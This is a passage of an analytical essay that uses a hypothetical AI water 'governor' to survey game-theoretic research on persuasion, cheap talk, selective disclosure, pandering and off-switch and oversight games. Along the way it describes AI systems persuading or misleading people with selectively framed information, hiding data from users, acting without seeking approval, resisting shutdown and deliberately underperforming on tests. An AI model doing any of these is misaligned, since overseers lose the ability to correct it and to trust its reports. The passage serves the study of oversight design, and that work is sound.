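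The distinction between governing and completing a task is reasonable, and it accounts for the self-driving car. Accident statistics can show whether the car is safer, and the passenger and the car want the same outcome, so the case resembles Lazar's medical one. But the distinction doesn't settle every case. An AI that reads a gauge and shuts valves to keep the wells from failing is completing a safety-critical task from start to finish, but it is also deciding who gets water. Amodei's post doesn't say whether this counts as governing or completing a task, and it doesn't mention his February remark about safety-critical cases.

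Observers disagreed about whether to believe Dario Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but thought that none of the AI companies had a workable alternative to a handover except not building superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and pointed to more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic.

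OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, on the grounds that something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control, even if it is perfectly aligned. Such limits would address the gap that worries Rost, but they wouldn't help a town whose governor has ordinary intelligence and owns the only gauge.

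## What a better-informed governor can do with its advantage

A council that can overrule its governor still has to decide based on what it knows, and in the town most of that comes from the governor. Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to influence what people do: change their incentives, make an action easier, or give them information. He calls the third persuasion, and he studies how it works on people who reason correctly and understand how the information came about.

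### Persuasion by a rule that everyone knows

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) starts with a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to run and must report the result honestly. The judge knows that the prosecutor wants convictions and that only 30% of defendants are guilty, but he can still get her to convict 60% of them.

The same numbers fit the aquifer. Suppose 100 years each begin with the water at level 14, and the governor knows which years will be dry, as it could in a simulation by reading the random draws in advance. Residents know only that each year has a 0.3 chance of being dry. They consider a year of needless rationing just as bad as a year of failed wells, so they vote for rationing only if they think a dry year is at least 50% likely. The governor wants rationing every year because it saves on pumping.

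If the governor says nothing, residents still put the chance of a dry year at 0.3 and refuse rationing every year. If it always tells them the truth, they accept in the 30 dry years out of 100. It can get them to accept more often by announcing "dry" before every dry year and also before 3/7 of the wet ones, chosen at random. Since 3/7 of 70 is 30, residents hear "dry" in 60 years, and 30 of those turn out dry. A resident who knows the rule and hears "dry" puts the chance of a dry year at 30/60, which is just high enough to accept rationing, so the town accepts it in 60 years out of 100.

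| What the governor announces | Years with rationing | Needless rationing | Wells fail | Years residents chose well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| The truth every year | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| "Dry" in all dry years and 3/7 of wet ones | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The residents reason correctly throughout, yet they make 30 fewer good decisions than they would with full disclosure. They are also no better off than if the governor had never spoken, because they have swapped 30 years of failed wells for 30 years of needless rationing, which they think equally bad. The governor gets the whole benefit of its perfect knowledge of next year's weather.

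The governor can't push acceptance above 60%. Residents will ignore "dry" announcements unless at least half of them are right, and only 30 years in 100 are dry, so the governor can announce "dry" in at most 60. In general, if the chance of a dry year is p and residents need a chance of at least t to accept, where t is larger than p, the ceiling is p/t. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would gain the persuader more, so this limits what any governor can achieve by informing people who reason well.

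The governor can get the same effect without a random draw by issuing a drought alert for the driest 60% of forecasts. The alert would look like an ordinary public service. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention schools that choose coarse grades and agencies that choose how to score hospitals.

They also show that two features of the example hold quite generally. The audience is certain that it is making the right choice when it does what the persuader least wants, but is usually indifferent between that choice and another when it does what the persuader wants. In the town, every announcement of "wet" is correct, and half the announcements of "dry" are false alarms. A well-meaning forecaster who was more afraid of dry wells than the residents are might produce the same record, so the residents can't tell from it which kind of governor they have.

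Residents could defend themselves with a town charter that permits rationing only when a dry year is at least 90% likely. The governor could then raise at most one false alarm for every nine correct ones, or about 3 in 100 years, and residents would choose well in the other 97 or so. They do better by committing to a stricter standard than the one they believe in. But if the governor's best honest forecast is never more than 80% certain, the charter blocks rationing that the residents would want.

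All this depends on the governor committing to its rule before it sees the weather and then reporting honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that this is a strong assumption but give cases where it roughly holds, such as medical trials, which researchers must register before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider the results. An AI governor might satisfy it more easily than an official could, by publishing the code that produces its announcements, if residents can check that it runs that code. A say in choosing the rule would protect residents from this kind of influence, but publishing the rule does not, because the scheme works only if they know the rule and believe it.

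### True information that leaves everyone worse off

With several groups of voters, even complete honesty can do harm. Suppose three districts vote by majority on a pumping scheme. One district always loses 3 from the scheme and the others gain 1 each, but only the governor knows which district will lose. Without that information, each district expects (1 + 1 − 3)/3, a loss of a third, so all three vote no. If the governor truthfully publishes which district will lose before each vote, the other two vote yes and the scheme passes every time. Over many votes, each district then loses an average of a third per vote. The fault lies in a voting rule that lets two districts impose a loss on the third, but they need the governor's information to use it.

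A governor with household meters can also tell different people different things. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms and political campaigners that use personal data to decide what to disclose to each person. In the model, both the senders and the people they address can gain from this. A farmer, for example, presumably cares more about the irrigation forecast than about garden hoses. But the conclusions depend on how much the senders compete and on whether people are wary of the data collection. A town with one governor has no rival to supply the facts the governor leaves out.

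### What words alone can convey

Now suppose the governor can say anything without penalty and residents can't hold it to a rule. A governor that wants rationing every year would announce "dry" every year, so residents would stop listening and acceptance would fall from 60% to zero. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) shows more generally that if the informed party prefers the same action whatever the facts are, messages it can send without penalty can't influence anyone.

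Economists call such messages cheap talk. They can carry some information if the two sides' interests partly overlap, and Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, the informed party divides the possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. The further its aims are from the listener's, the fewer and wider the intervals it can credibly distinguish.

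Suppose the right severity of rationing for the town is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the governor knows it. The council picks the actual severity, and its loss is the square of the difference between the actual and right severity. The governor's loss has the same form, but its ideal severity is always 0.1 higher than the council's, and this difference is its bias.

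The council can't rely on exact reports from the governor. If it believed them, a governor that knew the right severity was 0.4 would report 0.5 to get what it wanted. The council would learn to subtract 0.1, the governor would add more to compensate, and so on.

Two vague messages can work. Suppose the governor says "mild" if the right severity is below some boundary x and "severe" if it is above. The council responds with the middle of whichever interval it hears, so it picks x/2 or (1 + x)/2. For neither side to want to change, a governor whose true value is exactly x must be indifferent between the two responses, which means that its ideal, x + 0.1, lies halfway between them:

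x + 0.1 = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 0.3.

The council therefore sets severity at 0.15 after "mild" and 0.65 after "severe". At the boundary, the governor would like 0.4, which is 0.25 from each of these levels. The governor prefers the response to "mild" below the boundary and the response to "severe" above it, so it has no reason to lie.

A third message is impossible. *Cheap Talk* (Dean 2017), a set of lecture slides, applies the same condition at every boundary and derives that each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. Here the difference is 0.4. Three intervals would have lengths L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8, and their total, 3L + 1.2, is more than 1 even if L is zero. Three messages need a bias below 1/12, and two need a bias below 1/4. Because the intervals get longer towards the top, the governor's reports are vaguest when it calls for the most rationing.

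Even these messages aren't guaranteed. Sobel points out that there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the governor's words are unrelated to the facts and the council ignores them. This equilibrium exists even when both sides want the same thing. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that the interval equilibria exist and gave a correct proof.

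In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) calculate the council's average loss in the same case as 37/1200, or about 0.031. With no information, the council would choose 0.5 every time and lose about 0.083 on average, so the two vague words remove well over half of the loss.

The council would do even better by letting the governor set the severity. The severity would always be 0.1 too high, so the loss would be 0.1 squared, or 0.01. That is less than a third of what the council loses when it listens to the governor but makes the decision itself. This is the strongest argument in the model for handing over power, and it shows how much citizens lose by keeping the final say. But it assumes that the council knows the bias is 0.1. If the bias were above about 0.29, the council would lose more by handing over the decision than by ignoring the governor entirely. As the town has already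 found, residents can have great difficulty learning what their governor is trying to achieve.

The governor is also worse off because it lacks credibility. Its average loss is about 0.041 under the two-message arrangement, but it would be only 0.01 if the governor could prove that its reports were exact, because the council would then choose the right severity every time. A governor with a small bias therefore has good reason to want someone to check its reports.

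Blume and colleagues show that a slightly unreliable channel can also let more information through. Replacing one message in 126 with a random one makes three intervals possible and reduces the council's loss from 37/1200 to 36/1200. The council can't be sure that a low report is genuine, so it responds with a slightly higher severity. That is what the governor wanted, so it has less reason to exaggerate. The gain is too small to justify making the channel unreliable on purpose.

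A governor is more likely to be believed when it makes comparisons. Sobel describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a sender with several matters to report can credibly rank them, even if it can't credibly say how serious any one is. A governor that wants more rationing everywhere might be believed when it says that the east needs it more than the west. The result requires, among other things, that the districts' needs are independent and that the governor has no favourite, and these conditions may not hold in the town. A second informed adviser can also help. If both advisers' biases are small enough, there can be an equilibrium in which both tell the truth.

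### Evidence the governor can withhold but not fake

If a sealed gauge printed dated readings, the governor could withhold a reading but couldn't invent one. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed that secrecy may break down in this situation even if no law forbids it.

Suppose the level is 12, 14, 16, 18 or 20, each equally likely, and residents will accept more rationing the lower they think it is. The governor wants as much rationing as possible, so it wants them to think the level is low. If it publishes nothing and residents infer nothing from that, they assume the average, 16, so a governor with a reading of 12 or 14 would rather publish. Once residents realise this, they take silence to mean 16, 18 or 20, with an average of 18, so a governor with a reading of 16 publishes too. Residents then take silence to mean 18 or 20, with an average of 19, so a governor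 with a reading of 18 also publishes. Only a governor with a reading of 20 has nothing to gain from publishing, so residents can infer from silence that the level is 20.

Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls the residents' response extreme skepticism, because they assume anyone who withholds information has the worst possible reason. He states two conditions for unraveling, that communication costs nothing and that people can detect when information is missing.

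The second condition is fragile. Suppose the gauge is broken one year in five and residents can't tell when. A silent governor may be hiding a high reading or may have no reading to publish. If the governor hides readings of 18 and 20, the average level given silence is about 17.8, lower than either hidden reading. The governor therefore benefits from staying silent, and the secrecy lasts. Publishing the gauge's maintenance record could thus matter as much as publishing the readings.

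Sobel's example of evidence that works in only one direction is a pianist. By performing, she can prove that she plays at least that well, but not that she can't play better. A governor that holds many readings and publishes a selection has a similar problem. It can prove that it has a worrying reading from the south well, but it can't easily prove that it has no reassuring ones.

Unraveling also requires residents to know which way the governor leans. Sobel notes that full revelation depends on both sides ranking the information in the same order. If residents can't tell whether their governor wants more rationing to save on pumping or less rationing to please the farmers, they don't know whether a silent governor is hiding a high level or a low one, so they can't discourage silence by assuming the level it would most want to hide.

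Finally, people may not be suspicious enough of what a governor leaves out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this kind of suspicion in a laboratory game between informed senders and uninformed receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be credulous, and they were right on average about how credulous receivers were. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders left out unless they got repeated feedback. A town that votes on water once a year would get that feedback slowly, but a governor that serves many towns could learn how credulous each of them is.

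### Doing what the citizens expect

A governor that wants exactly what the residents want can still make bad decisions if it also wants to keep its job. It may do what uninformed residents expect even when it knows another choice would be better, which political scientists call pandering.

Suppose the governor can now ration without a vote, but each spring residents choose whether to replace it, after it has decided whether to ration and before anyone has seen the weather. They think it is equally likely to be a good forecaster, which is always right about the coming year, or a mediocre one, which is right 80% of the time. If both kinds follow their forecasts, the good one rations in 30 years out of 100. The mediocre one rations in 38, because it correctly predicts 24 of the 30 dry years and wrongly predicts a dry year in 14 of the 70 wet ones.

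Rationing therefore lowers residents' confidence in their governor. Residents who see rationing put the chance that their governor is good at 30/68, or 44%, while those who see open taps put it at 70/132, or 53%. If a replacement would have an even chance of being good, residents will dismiss any governor that rations. A good governor that knows a drought is coming, but wants badly enough to stay in office, will leave the taps open even though the wells will then fail.

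If the vote comes after the dry year, the incentive reverses. Voters keep a governor that rationed, because it has a 56% chance of being good, and remove one that left the taps open, because it is certainly mediocre.

In *Leadership and Pandering*, Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts (2001) analysed a model of this kind for elected executives and found that pandering depends on how likely voters are to learn whether a policy worked before they vote, and on how close the contest is. In the town, residents would keep their governor whatever it did if a replacement had only a 30% chance of being good, and would dismiss it whatever it did if the chance were 60%. In both cases pandering would not help the governor stay in office, so it might as well do the right thing.

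Maskin and Tirole's model in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004) includes officials who don't share the public's aims. Elections let voters remove such officials, but they also push well-meaning ones to pander. Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials who don't face re-election, such as judges, are better suited to decisions where the public knows little about the right answer and takes a long time to learn it. Groundwater seems to fit that description, since the Arizona forecast covered a decade. This argument favours protecting a governor from removal where its information advantage is greatest, which is also where Pettit would most fear domination. Publishing results sooner, or moving the vote to the autumn, would reduce pandering while keeping the citizens' power to remove the governor.

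An AI governor might not care about staying in office, but developers often train language models for human approval, using people's choices between outputs to teach the model what they prefer. A person who rates an answer they can't check is in much the same position as a resident who votes before seeing the weather. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments from 2024 in which optimising language models for human feedback taught them to mislead people. It also cites a theoretical result that such training can reward a model for hiding error messages.

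### Hiding things from someone whose goals it shares

Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant with no such flaw would ever have reason to hide something. In their model, a human and an AI assistant want exactly the same outcome, but only the human knows what it is, and each sees only part of the world. The assistant interferes with the human's observations if it takes an action that leaves her less informed than another available action with the same effects on the world would have.

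Emmons and colleagues begin with a reassuring example, in which an assistant tries to install software on a remote machine for a user. The installation has a 50% chance of success, and the assistant can turn on a log that shows her whether it worked. She then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without the log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she doesn't run it. With the log, she runs it only after a success, which raises her expected value to 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns the log on, even though this reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that when an assistant has no private information, at least one optimal pair of strategies for the assistant and the human involves no interference with what the human observes.

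The answer changes when the assistant has private information. In the next example, the human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible with her other software. She picks one from the list, and both score 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The assistant can remove versions from the list but can't send her a message. It does best by removing the incompatible versions, so that any version she picks will work. Every best strategy in this game involves interference, even though the assistant fully shares her goals and she makes no mistakes.

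The example depends on the assistant having no way to send her messages. Emmons and colleagues prove that if it can send unlimited messages without penalty, at least one of the best pairs of strategies for the two of them involves no interference, because the assistant can show her the full list and tell her which versions work. They doubt that this settles the matter in practice, since messages take time to read and people don't always understand them.

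It also matters whether the human knows the assistant's strategy. Someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, while someone who doesn't know this just sees a list with items missing. Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference a second time, for whole strategies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies, one for the human and one for the assistant, that avoids interference in this sense. This is close to Lazar's point about publicity. A governor that leaves contaminated wells off the public map informs residents who know that this is why wells disappear from it, but residents who don't know may think those wells were never there.

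Human error gives even a fully transparent assistant another reason to withhold information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the better setting's exact value, while a short summary only identifies which setting is better, leaving the user to expect an average value of 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when less seems to be at stake. Under one version of that assumption, the user chooses correctly 98% of the time with the summary and gets about 3.93 on average. With the manual, she almost always chooses correctly when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, so she gets about 3.86 on average. The assistant should therefore give her the summary. The difference is small and depends on a particular formula for human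 error, which Emmons and colleagues did not test on people.

In another simulation, a human chose among five products. She and the assistant each saw different attributes, and the assistant could hide products from her. When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid made the average result worse. The more it knew that she didn't, the more it gained by hiding products, though hiding too many kept her from using what she knew. If she chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, which in effect made the choice for her.

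These results cover one human and one assistant with identical goals. A town has thousands of residents who disagree, and they can't tell from the map whether the governor hid a well for their safety or to save on pumping. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. For the map, this could be as simple as a note that the governor has left out three wells, with a link to show them.

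## When citizens should override a governor that knows more

If residents lift rationing when the aquifer stands at 14, the wells have a 0.3 chance of running dry, and residents may lift it only because nobody told them the level. A well-meaning governor that foresees this has a reason to act before they can stop it. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in the case of one person who can switch off one machine.

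*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. The human knows what the action is worth to her, and switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the governor thinks a rationing order has a 0.8 chance of being worth 10 to residents and a 0.2 chance of being worth −20, depending on how much they mind losing their gardens. If it acts at once, the order is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If it waits for residents to decide, they allow the order in the good case and block it in the bad one, so the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a rational human to decide, and does strictly better when it thinks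 the action could turn out either way.

But residents sometimes make mistakes. If they choose wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the governor should wait only if they err less than a third of the time. If it is 95% sure that the order is good, it should wait only if they err less than about a tenth of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not give her an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

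Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too much confidence is hard to correct, but one with too little is ineffective, so designers can't simply make a robot as unsure as possible to secure its deference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about what they want.

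### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In this version, a random draw fixes the state of the world, and the human and her AI assistant each observe part of that state. The assistant then acts, waits or shuts itself off. If it waits, the human either approves the action or turns the assistant off. Both get the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. Answering doesn't reduce the payoff, but she can intervene only if the assistant waits.

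In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The code for deleting the files is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
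| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0 she expects a payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from approving, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair does best if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits when the code is modern. She can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so she correctly refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. An assistant that never waited could average at most 1/2.

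Under the best policy, the user keeps her veto where a mistake would crash her computer and loses it where a mistake would mean a loss of 1. A town might similarly let its governor order small restrictions on its own but require it to ask before cutting off a district. The user and assistant wouldn't need this compromise if the assistant could tell her which code it has. It could then wait every time, and the pair would get 2, the highest possible payoff in this game.

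Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can decide alone without lowering the payoff, even if it doesn't know the full state. On these terms, a governor could justify never asking residents only if they knew nothing relevant that it didn't. Garber and colleagues also prove that better information for either side never lowers the best payoff the two can reach together.

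### How informing people can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues show that a helpful assistant may defer less to a better-informed user, though one might expect it to defer more. In a variant of the file example, the user's system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the assistant sees whether the code is type A or type B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
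| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, running the code loses on average, so she refuses. If it is 2, she approves. The assistant's best policy is to wait every time, and the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose she sees the full version number. The assistant should run type A code at once and wait only when the code is type B. When it waits, she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on the other two. The code runs in every case except the one with a payoff of −5, so the average payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. But the assistant waits less often, only half the time.

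Her new knowledge helps with type B code, which is harmful on 1.0 and useful on 1.1. Type A code has the opposite effects, so the same choices would be wrong. She can't see the type, but if the assistant asks only about type B, she can infer the type from its request. If the assistant had continued to wait every time, the average payoff would have been 7/6.

Restricting the assistant's information can also backfire. In another example, an assistant decides whether to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. When it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it acts alone only if there are many. When it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3. Similarly, limiting a governor's data to make it consult a town's citizens more often might have the opposite effect.

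Partial communication can have an even larger effect. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the assistant sees one of three facts. With no way to send messages, it always waits. With two possible messages, it may wait only 2% of the time or even less, depending on how likely each fact is. With three messages, it can report everything and can again always wait. The payoff rises at each step, from 7.5 to 9.75 to 10.25. These examples prove that such situations can happen, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they do in practice.

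*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposed a design that waits regardless of what each side knows. The system weights five aims so that deference, the first, always outranks ordinary usefulness, the last. The three in between are keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, and avoiding irreversible effects. In the first file example, an assistant built this way would get 1 instead of 7/4 if it couldn't describe the code, and 2 if it could. Guaranteeing deference therefore loses little when the system can explain what it knows.

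Nayebi also proves that a system can obey every correction and still do net harm, or resist correction and still do good. To guarantee that his design benefits people, he assumes that they stop any action that looks harmful given what they know, and that shutting the system down does no harm on average. The second assumption may not hold for the town, because blocking a rationing order at a level of 14 can leave the wells dry.

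### When a request counts as a warning

In the file examples, the user understands what it means when the assistant asks. Garber and colleagues also find that if a user draws no conclusion from a request, giving her more information can lower the payoff. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) calculates how large a loss that misunderstanding can cause.

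A warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf, worth +430 to the operator if the rack is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot can detect a failing bracket, but the operator knows only that the chance of one is 0.30. Her expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would approve the retrieval if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking, even when it has detected a failing bracket.

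Suppose instead that both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. When it asks, the operator can infer that the retrieval would leave her 840 worse off, so she stops it. The robot is unsure of her priorities and puts the chance that she would want to stop it at 0.5. The average gain over never asking is 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

Asking the operator benefits the team if the chance that she would want to stop a hazardous retrieval is above 100/840, or about 0.12. But an operator who ignores the meaning of a request will stop the robot only if she already thinks the chance of a hazard is above 430/1270, or about 0.34. Avoidable harm occurs when the first chance is above 0.12 and the second is 0.34 or less, because the robot knows that the action is harmful and that shutdown would help, but the operator trusts her original estimate and doesn't stop it.

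This can make a good reputation dangerous. If the chance of a hazard were 0.35, the robot would make requests and the operator would act on them. An operator who wants to avoid hazards would get an average payoff of about 245 per retrieval, including the penalty for asking, compared with 49 when the chance is 0.30. Residents with a usually reliable governor could make the same mistake by treating its rare request for a vote as a formality.

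Repetition shrinks the region of avoidable harm because the operator sees the results. In Tong's example, a single hazardous retrieval is enough to change her estimate that the bracket is broken. The robot usually topples the stack or drops the item, which never happens with a sound rack. Even the mildest result, a normal pick followed by instability, is twice as likely when the bracket is broken, and would raise her estimate from 0.30 to 0.46. But she learns this at an average cost of 840.

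A town would probably learn more slowly. Suppose wells fail in 30% of years under a careless governor and 10% under a careful one, and residents initially think there is a 10% chance that theirs is careless. If they intervene only once they think that chance exceeds 34%, Tong's formula gives an average wait of between 10 and 17 years.

The robot can also teach the operator what its requests mean by asking even when it expects her to ignore the request. If it asks only about hazards, she can infer from one request that the rack is unsafe and stop the robot from the next round on. Tong shows that this policy beats never asking if the chance that she would want to stop the robot is above 0.12 divided by the weight on the next round, or about 0.13 for a weight of 0.9. Tong does not compare it with letting her learn from accidents. The signal loses its meaning if the robot also asks about sound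 racks.

Tong's operator can't stop an action unless the robot asks. Overman and Bayati (2025) proposed this rule in *The Oversight Game* to study settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible. They prove that under certain conditions on the payoffs, an AI can't gain from acting more independently in a way that harms the human. They treat these conditions as requirements for designers to meet, not as facts about existing systems.

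One of their simulations suggests that an overseer can be useful even if it knows much less than the AI. An AI had to cross a grid containing lava. Its simulated human overseer didn't know where the AI was going and picked at random among moves that avoided immediate danger. The AI learned to ask the overseer when it was near lava, the overseer learned to intervene there, and the AI completed the task without touching the lava. Similarly, residents who can't forecast rainfall can still tell when a hospital has no water.

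### A limit set in advance

So far the governor has chosen when to ask citizens. Citizens can instead decide in advance what it may never do without their approval, which amounts to overriding a whole class of decisions. They then need to know only whether the governor did one of these things without approval, not the facts of each case.

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, studied this kind of limit for a central bank. The bank in their model shares society's goals and has private information about the economy. But once people have agreed on wages expecting low inflation, the bank has an incentive to reduce unemployment by raising inflation above what they expected. People anticipate this and demand higher wages, so inflation rises without reducing unemployment.

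A strict rule would remove the temptation but waste the bank's information. Athey and colleagues found that, under fairly general conditions, the best solution is to cap inflation and let the bank choose any rate below the cap. The stronger the temptation, the lower the cap should be, and if the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no discretion.

Their 2003 working paper of the same title gives an example where a single number measures the temptation. If the bank's private information is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, the bank should have complete discretion when the temptation is 0. At 3/8, the best cap binds half the time, and at 1 or above the bank should have no discretion.

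The same idea improves the earlier bargain between the town council and its governor. Rationing severity runs from 0 to 1, and the governor wants it to be higher than the council does by a fixed bias. Suppose the council lets the governor choose any severity up to a cap c. The cap limits the governor when the right severity is above c − bias. The best cap equals the average right severity in those cases, so c = (c − bias + 1)/2, which simplifies to c = 1 − bias.

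| Governor's bias | Best cap | Loss if the council ignores the governor | Loss if the governor chooses freely | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.1, the cap hardly matters. With a bias of 0.3, giving the governor complete freedom is worse than ignoring it, but the cap makes its knowledge useful again. At 0.5, the governor always chooses the cap, so it has no discretion in practice. Residents can enforce these caps by checking how much water reaches their taps, even if they never learn the level of the aquifer.

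A fixed cap will sometimes bind in a real emergency. Athey and colleagues suggest letting the cap respond to public information but not to the bank's private information. The town could allow stricter rationing after a winter that everyone saw was dry, but it shouldn't raise the cap on the governor's word alone.

The council also has to know which way the governor is biased. A cap on rationing won't stop a governor from rationing too little to please farmers, so the town would need a minimum for that. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a different kind of limit, for someone who has no reliable probabilities. The best rule in that case keeps a default action, forbids small departures from it, and allows discretion over a range of larger ones. Under such a rule, the town's governor could impose no rationing or substantial rationing, but not the small additions that a slight bias might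 favour.

Whether it helps to test the governor before setting its limits can depend on how its abilities relate to its bias. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) considers an AI whose abilities and goals are both unknown. A capable system can deliberately do badly on a test, but an incapable one can't fake success. If more capable systems are less biased, a designer can reward good results with more freedom, so capable systems have no reason to hide their abilities. If more capable systems are more biased, they would hide their abilities to avoid tighter limits. The designer then does best by setting the same limits for all systems, so the test is useless for setting them.

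### From one user to a town

In Garber's and Tong's games, the human and the machine share one payoff, but a town has no such payoff. Suppose an order is worth 1 to each of 60 households and −10 to each of the other 40. A majority would let it stand, although its total effect is −340. In the Off-Switch Game, the robot can infer from the human's choice whether the action is good for her. A governor can learn from a majority vote which side has more people, but not how much each household stands to lose.

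Residents can reasonably disagree about whether the town should decide by adding up gains and losses. A governor that decides this way might conclude that the voters had made a mistake, and treat them like the toddler in the car. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, notes that developers, operators and users may all have claims on an agent, and that deciding whose interests come first is partly a normative question. It also distinguishes an agent that defers to legitimate authorities from one that obeys anyone. The town therefore has to settle who can override its governor, and by what procedure, before a dispute begins.

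*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the off-switch problem to several agents and finds that suitable uncertainty can lead to deference in particular cases. That helps a designer get a machine to accept correction, but it doesn't settle whose correction should count in the town.

The governor's goals may also differ from those of the residents. In the first file example, suppose the user fears that her assistant may be hasty, running all code without asking. A rule that forces it to wait every time gives her 1 on average. If she lets it choose when to wait, she gets 7/4 from a helpful assistant and 1/2 from a hasty one. Letting it choose is therefore better on average if the chance that it is hasty is below 60%.

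If the loss from a crash is 50 instead of 5, she still gets 7/4 from the helpful assistant, because it never causes a crash. The hasty assistant's average falls to −10.75, so she should force the assistant to wait if there is more than a 6% chance that it is hasty. A citizen who thinks the governor is probably trustworthy can therefore still have good reason to insist on approving its most dangerous decisions.

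The scope of the governor's job matters for the same reason. The town risks much less by giving a governor authority over one aquifer than over everything. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) concludes that delegating to a misaligned AI can be rational in a particular context, but that delegating everything requires nearly perfect alignment. *Friend or Foe* (2025) examines how a designer who can't tell whether an AI wants to help or harm can limit the damage by restricting the AI's information and discretion.

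A payoff of 7/4 doesn't establish that the assistant has the right to decide, even if it is perfectly helpful. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff in such models may leave out some of what people care about. Residents might prefer an average payoff of 1 with the final say to 7/4 without it. They could also choose the higher payoff by voting to let the governor order minor restrictions without asking. The governor's discretion would then have the democratic authorisation that Lazar requires, and residents could withdraw it. In the off-switch games, the human gets a say only because the machine chooses to wait, so a town needs a way to stop its governor that works whether or not the governor asks.

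The governor's better knowledge of water does not make residents' judgement redundant either. Take again the household with the swimming pool and the one with the dialysis machine, whose meters look alike. Suppose cutting off a household is worth 2 to the town if it has a pool and −20 if it has a dialysis patient. If the governor is 95% sure that a particular household has a pool, cutting it off is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.9 on average.

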